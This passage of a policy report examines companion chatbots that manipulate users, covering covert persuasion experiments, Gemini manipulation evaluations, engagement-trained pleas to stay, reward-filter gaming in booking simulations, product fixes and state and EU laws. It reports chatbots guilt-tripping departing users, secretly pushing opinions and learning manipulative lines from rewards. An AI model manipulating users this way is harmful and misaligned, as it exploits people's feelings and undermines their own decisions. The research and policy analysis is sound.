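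Everyone in the five-day trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the change came from the chatbot and how much from thinking about relationships every day. The cause is also unclear in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people's agreement with an AI rose from a little over 20% to 28.5% over a month of conversations. They may have become more compliant or learned that the AI was usually right.

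### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test so far of whether influence builds up over time, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general assistant and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After a month to get used to it, 3,160 of them continued for eight weeks. For some, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The others used the ordinary assistant, and some of those had one openly persuasive chat on the same subject at the end.

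Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on the same question, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point and the open chat by 21. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was building up.

One reason is that the assistant rarely got the chance. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people whom the assistant actually reached:

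0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open chat. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets isn't very persuasive, and people who had more of these conversations weren't persuaded more.

This should lower our estimate of what a company could do by quietly changing a general assistant's instructions. It is weaker evidence about the companion in Barnes's forecast, which would have months to influence someone fond of it. The assistant in the study planned trips and checked facts, and the researchers had told it to be discreet. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved more (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance.

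Persuasion can also outlast a conversation. In experiments Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. No experiment has yet followed people who talked to a companion chatbot for six months or a year while it steadily pushed an opinion, a purchase or a feeling of obligation.

### How laboratories test for manipulation

A company assessing whether its model is dangerous can ask whether the model is able to manipulate people when told to, whether it does so without being told, and whether people change what they believe or do as a result. A model could manipulate only when told to, or try to manipulate people without changing their beliefs or behavior.

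*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. One version of the model was told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. Another was given the goal without the tactics and told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for the same side. Afterwards, people could sign a petition, stake part of a bonus on their chosen investment or give up part of the bonus for a supplement trial. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, but participants didn't know that until the end.

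In the policy chats, other software found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and in 8.8% from the version given only the goal. The lower figure is the better measure of how readily Gemini manipulates without being told to. But that version still had a side to argue for, so the figure doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people who make ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

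Using more tactics didn't reliably produce more influence. On policy and investments, both versions usually changed more minds than the cards did, but most comparisons between the two versions showed no difference. On supplements, only the version with manipulative instructions was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences. Counting manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor way to measure how much those replies changed people's decisions.

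People were less likely to change their minds or act in the way the model was promoting in conversations where it used guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other people or groups. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when people were already resisting. Still, the result agrees with experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, where guilt was the weakest of the parting appeals.

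Google published some of these results earlier, in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A threshold for manipulation is hard to set from such tests because they measure the model's effect relative to the cards, so more convincing cards would make the same model look safer. This may have happened with the supplements, where the cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually convincing. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

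The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both of the large studies of political conversation by Hackenburg and colleagues. Those studies measured how much models could change people's opinions when told to persuade them, so they provide little evidence of whether models would try to do so unprompted. Benchmarks instead test how models tend to behave. DarkBench, for example, checks a model's replies for manipulative patterns, including attempts to retain users, but no human takes part, so it can't show whether the attempts work.

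These distinctions matter when reading the safety reports that companies publish with new models, since some of these reports now mention manipulation. A low rate of manipulative replies suggests little willingness to manipulate under the conditions tested, but a company that sells companion chatbots could still give the same model a jealous character and a reason to keep its user talking. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that future tests might cover.

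### From political opinions to guilt, attachment and spending

Larger and better-trained models gained much of their influence over political opinions by supplying more claims, but a plea for the user to stay contains hardly any information. When Theo says he will sit alone in the dark, a model with ten times the computing power would have no more facts to add. It might choose its moment better or sound more hurt, but nobody knows how much that would add. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the stock curiosity hook used no profile of the user and worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

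Better models may also be less likely to use such lines. In tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely far less often than Qwen3-32B, though the developers' safety training probably explains more of that gap than size does. A company running an open model could undo that training, so growing manipulative ability might first appear in apps that don't use the strongest models.

Testing whether model size affects parting appeals would be fairly cheap. Researchers could run De Freitas's companion, Jessie, on a small, a medium and a large model with the same instructions, and have each model write its own appeal. They would need about 1,300 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-second difference, judging by how much people's times varied in the original guilt group. If half of the participants first spent a week telling Jessie about their lives, the same experiment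 would show whether personal data made the appeals more effective.

Attachment is even further removed from these political results. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmest model didn't produce the most attachment. Warmth doesn't always change behaviour, either. In experiments reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected how much people trusted it, but didn't consistently affect how much they gave to charity.

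There is better evidence that chatbots can influence spending. Gemini persuaded people to stake their own bonuses, and AI raised more in real donations than professional canvassers did. But the sums were small, and people made each decision only once, after talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. Willingness to pay for an iPhone is a poor guide to whether someone will keep paying for a relationship with a chatbot, as Replika subscribers do.

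The eight-week experiment may also underestimate what a companion could do, because the assistant rarely had a chance to make a political argument. A companion has a chance to persuade whenever its user says goodnight, and an app can show a price at any time. But users noticed even the restrained political persuasion. They were somewhat more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, although they hadn't used it any less during the study.

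Training a chatbot on users' approval might discourage open campaigning for a similar reason. Velez and colleagues told the assistant to persuade openly when answering the same messages, and software that predicts users' preferences scored those replies lower than the discreet ones. This training could still favour a plea to stay if enough users find it touching.

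## What product rules and laws can prevent

A company can delete a line such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" from its companion app if an employee scripted it, but there is no script to delete if the model learned to write such lines because users rewarded them. A ban on manipulative design might not cover learned lines if it requires proof of purpose, because purpose is hard to prove when nobody planned them. A rule about what a chatbot may send applies to both scripted and learned lines.

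### What a company can change

A company can start by changing what it rewards in training. Chai's scoring model penalised any reply that let users end the conversation. A company could instead leave goodbyes out of the training data, or count a plain farewell as a success.

The company could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a second model detects a plea to stay, but the penalty would have to be large enough to make up for pleas the detector misses. Suppose a plea raises the chance that a user keeps writing from 10% to 40%, and each continued conversation earns one point. Pleading then gains 0.3 points on average. If the detector catches 60% of pleas, the penalty must exceed 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 points to outweigh that gain. If the company sets it at 0.6 points but the detector catches only 10% of subtler pleas, the average penalty for those is just 0.06 points, and training will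 favour them. Something similar happened in the booking simulations, where filtering out lies taught the model to talk people out of booking.

The company therefore also needs to check replies before sending them. When a user says goodbye, software can check the draft reply for guilt, distress or an empty teaser and, if it finds any, send a plain farewell instead. This works whether the plea came from an employee, a persona prompt or training. But it misses the many users who leave without saying goodbye, and notifications need the same check. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a 21-year-old woman whose Character.AI companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend's city, asking why she was with someone else, including one that read "I could be better."

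Sales are easier to control, because programmers write most upgrade screens by hand. An app could show the price before the companion offers anything and hold back upgrade messages for a day after a user mentions a death. It could also stop the companion from presenting a purchase as necessary for the relationship.

Restricting the memory store involves a trade-off. When Ines says goodbye, the app could give Theo's model the note about her landlord but withhold the note that she hates to let people down. The model might still infer the trait from the current conversation. Deleting all personal notes would protect her more, but it would also delete a note that a user had talked about suicide last week.

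Users could check some of this themselves if the app let them read, correct and delete its notes about them. The dashboard that Chen, Wu and colleagues built also displays the model's estimates of the user's traits and lets her change them. The probes that extract these estimates from the model can be badly wrong in natural conversation, so a company would have to test them on real chats. A "never ask me to stay" setting would be simpler, and a user would notice at once if it failed.

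Chen and Hiniker recommend that companion chatbots accept a break-up gracefully, stop ending every message with a question, and match the intimacy that the user shows instead of always increasing it. To match her intimacy, the chatbot must keep estimating how close she wants to be, and an app could also use that estimate against her. In the farewell audit, Flourish never responded manipulatively to a goodbye, which shows that a companion can let people leave, though nobody outside these companies knows how much revenue they would lose by doing so.

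### What companies say they do

OpenAI has published the most detailed results. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of a reported 800 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. It reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80% in ordinary use. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, its automated graders rated 97% of the new version's replies as compliant, up from 50% for the previous version. Human experts comparing the update with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired replies. The reply ratings use OpenAI's own standard and don't show whether users became less dependent.

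OpenAI also says that ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with that average, some teenagers could be talking to it for hours. In August 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

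Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, allows emotional support but discourages reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also rules out manipulating users against their interests, even if a business whose app runs on Claude instructs it to. That would cover Theo's guilt reply if his app ran on Claude. But a written principle doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as Sharma and colleagues' results for a preference model suggest. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a before-and-after figure for emotional reliance like OpenAI's.

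Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters in late 2025. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general objected that its limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Luka says it has added warnings against emotional dependence to Replika. Neither company seems to have published figures on how often its companions now plead with users, so outsiders would have to repeat the farewell audit to find out.

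### One message under six laws

Suppose Ines, an adult, says goodnight and Theo answers, "I exist solely for you, remember?" The table shows how six laws would probably treat that message.

| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must prove | Message to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | National regulators | A manipulative or deceptive technique, a distorted decision, and actual or likely significant harm | Probably allowed on its own |
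| US FTC Act | The FTC | Deception, or substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and benefits don't outweigh | Probably allowed on its own |
| California SB 243 | Injured users | A breach of the rules on notices, crises or minors, and an injury caused by it | Allowed |
| New York companion law | The state attorney general | A missing AI notice or crisis protocol | Allowed |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Injured users | For pleas at goodbye, that the company had reason to believe the user was a minor, didn't take reasonable measures, and caused an injury | Allowed |
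| Washington HB 2225 | Injured users or the state attorney general | For pleas at goodbye, that the company knew the user was a minor or aimed the chatbot at minors, and didn't take reasonable measures | Allowed |

The EU's ban, which has applied since February 2025, has the broadest wording. It covers techniques that have the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour, so a regulator needn't prove that the company intended this. The regulator would have to show that the message appreciably impaired Ines's ability to make an informed decision, and that she made a decision she otherwise wouldn't have. Significant harm would be the hardest to prove. The guilt appeal in De Freitas's experiment added only 26 seconds. According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a regulator could point to months of lost sleep, but it would need evidence about long-term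 use that researchers don't yet have.

The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The preamble lists extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations. A personality trait such as hating to let people down doesn't qualify, and a recent divorce probably doesn't either. An app that chose its plea because of what it knew about Ines would be exploiting a weakness as Rudinow defines it, but perhaps not a vulnerability as the Act defines it.

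The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Theo's message would, if anything, make it clearer that he isn't human, because no human exists solely for someone else. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, meaning rewards offered to users, not those used to train models. The final law contains neither provision. New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, and lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 for each day of violations, but it doesn't restrict what a companion says when a user says goodbye.

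Laws in Oregon and Washington describe Theo's tactic almost exactly, but their rules against it apply only when the user is a minor. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers unsolicited messages of "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" when a user wants to leave, along with other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar rule and also covers purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

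Even for minors, Oregon's rule on goodbyes seems to miss the tactic that worked best in De Freitas's experiment. In that tactic, the companion says it has one more thing to tell the user, which shows no distress and arouses no guilt. Washington's list isn't exhaustive, and it includes statements designed to discourage breaks, which might cover this tactic. Both states' clearest rules address guilt, which was the weakest appeal in the experiment, at least among people new to the companion.

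Proving injury is another obstacle. Oregon lets users recover $1,000 per violation, but only if they show a loss of money or property or some other actual injury. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act, and a court can triple the damages up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. But the state's consumer protection act lets private individuals sue only for injury to their business or property. A teenager who bought a subscription to calm a chatbot that acted upset would have a much better case than one who lost an hour's sleep.

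The rules also depend on what companies know about users' ages. California's extra protections apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives it little reason to find out. Oregon's law is stricter because it applies if the company "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. A system like Replika's, which reacted only when users said they were under 18, would identify few minors under either standard.

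Researchers could soon test whether these laws work by repeating the farewell audit in Oregon and Washington before and after 1 January, using accounts registered to teenagers and to adults. If an app now pleads in 31% of goodbyes, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 19% with 200 conversations per account type before that date and 200 after. A fall only on the teenagers' accounts would suggest the law caused it. If pleading also fell on the adults' accounts, the company might have changed the app for everyone because of the law, or replaced its model for some other reason.

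A Virginia bill would limit emotional dependence on chatbots among users of all ages, but the legislature has carried it over to 2027, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

These laws might not cover behaviour that a chatbot learned in training, because they refer to purpose or design. Oregon's rule against rewards and affirmations for minors applies if their purpose is to reinforce behaviour or maximise time in the app. Washington restricts excessive praise that is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". If a chatbot learned to flatter teenagers because its training rewarded responses that people approved of, its developer could argue that nobody designed the flattery. A plaintiff could answer that the company chose what to reward and kept the model after seeing the results, but would need internal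 documents to prove it.

The rules on goodbyes avoid most of this problem because they describe what the chatbot sends. They also require only reasonable measures, so a company that tested its model and filtered its replies would probably comply even if a few pleas got through. A company that never tested would have more trouble showing that its measures were reasonable. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the AI Act's ban can cover manipulation that a system learned in training, even if the provider didn't intend it.

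So these laws can cover behaviour that nobody programmed, if lawmakers have thought to describe it. They would be less effective against a model that pleads only with gameable users, because an inspector might never see it plead. California, Oregon and Washington will require companies to publish or report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not which user actions they reward in training or how often their chatbots plead.

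Tennessee considered regulating training directly. As introduced, Senate Bill 1493 would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or to act as a companion, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. The ban would have covered a company that trained a chatbot to comfort people honestly, but a company that rewarded thumbs-up ratings and accidentally produced a chatbot that pleaded with users could have argued that it never knowingly trained the model to form relationships. The legislature replaced the ban with a study of AI due by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's summary (2026), though Public Citizen still lists the measure as a ban on training manipulative chatbots.

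### Why a notice does little

Disclosure is the most common legal remedy. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 American states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

A notice that a chatbot is an AI helps someone who thinks a person is typing, but most companion-app users chose an app that sells artificial companions. Kirk and colleagues cite decades of research in which people responded socially to computers that greeted or flattered them, without mistaking them for humans. One of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed sent his companion photos of his bad staff meals, and the companion replied that she wished she could cook for him. He said they both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that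 she exists."

Theo's message can also make Ines feel guilty when she knows he isn't human, as long as she feels, even slightly, that something is waiting for her. Testifying on the Washington bill, Pincus argued that a notice every three hours couldn't counter a steady stream of manipulation (*HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). A half-hour chat at bedtime would end long before the second notice.

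A notice might do more if it told users something they didn't know. It could explain that the company earns more when they stay, or that a message like Theo's is a common way to keep people talking. In the experiments on political persuasion, a warning cut the persuasive effect by about half. Nobody seems to have tested such a warning on people who are fond of a companion chatbot, and it would work less well on those who already understand the tactic and feel guilty anyway.

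### Enforcement as of December 2026

The FTC conducted its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. It asked the seven companies how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. Their answers could settle much of the argument about training and design, but the agency doesn't seem to have published any findings.

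The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a 2026 investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and public reports don't show whether the agency is looking at emotional reliance.

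An older FTC case is closer to the complaint about Replika's sales methods. Some dating platforms sent "someone likes you" notifications to get people to subscribe. Match Group, which used such "fake love" messages, is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation, as Chen and Hiniker describe. Company records can disprove a claim that a real person is interested, but it is harder to say what is false about "I need you" when the user knows that a program wrote it.

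Eight states went further on 14 October 2026 and sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, Levy reports. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, which resembles one of the techniques on Washington's list. General consumer law may therefore cover some of this conduct without a special statute, but the states' claims are still allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them.

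*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion platforms had settled five wrongful-death cases by August 2026. Mills treats the settlements as evidence that companies are now liable for emotional design, but a settlement normally leaves liability undecided. Italy fined Luka for data protection breaches, and no regulator seems to have penalised a company because its companion chatbot pleaded with users to stay when they said goodbye.

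### Speech, paternalism and lost benefits

In the United States, a rule against particular chatbot messages could violate the First Amendment, even if it applied only to minors. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children on First Amendment grounds. Supporters of such a rule can reply that misleading commercial speech gets little protection, and that a chatbot's plea meant to keep a customer might count as misleading commercial speech. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. In May 2025, at an early stage of a wrongful-death case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. The parties later settled the case.

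The objection is stronger when a user has asked for a jealous character in a story. Oregon's rule covers only "unsolicited" messages of distress, so it may allow such characters. A law for adults could similarly make plain goodbyes the default but let users turn on a clingy character.

Some critics also object to the state deciding what a good relationship with a chatbot looks like. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes such bills as seeking to "regulate loneliness". The objection is fair when applied to limits on how long or how intimately adults may talk to a companion. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California has just imposed time limits, though only for minors, in a law that OpenAI supported. The objection is weaker against a rule on goodbyes. Ines has already decided to go to bed, and the rule would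 protect her decision from a company that profits if she changes it.

People could also lose companionship they value, because companies worried about lawsuits might make their chatbots colder or stop offering companions. Some of the students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts might have found a colder version useless. The month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots found little difference in users' social health, which weakens this objection for the average person but provides little evidence about users in crisis. Banning chatbots from pleading with users to stay would take away much less than banning affection, because a companion could still comfort Ines all evening and then wish her goodnight.

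Rules that apply only to children also affect adults, because a company that wants to be sure who is a child must check everyone's age. Adults may then have to show identity documents to an app that stores their most private conversations. According to MultiState, some states apply their restrictions to all users to avoid this. A rule on goodbyes would suit that approach, since the company wouldn't need to know anyone's age.
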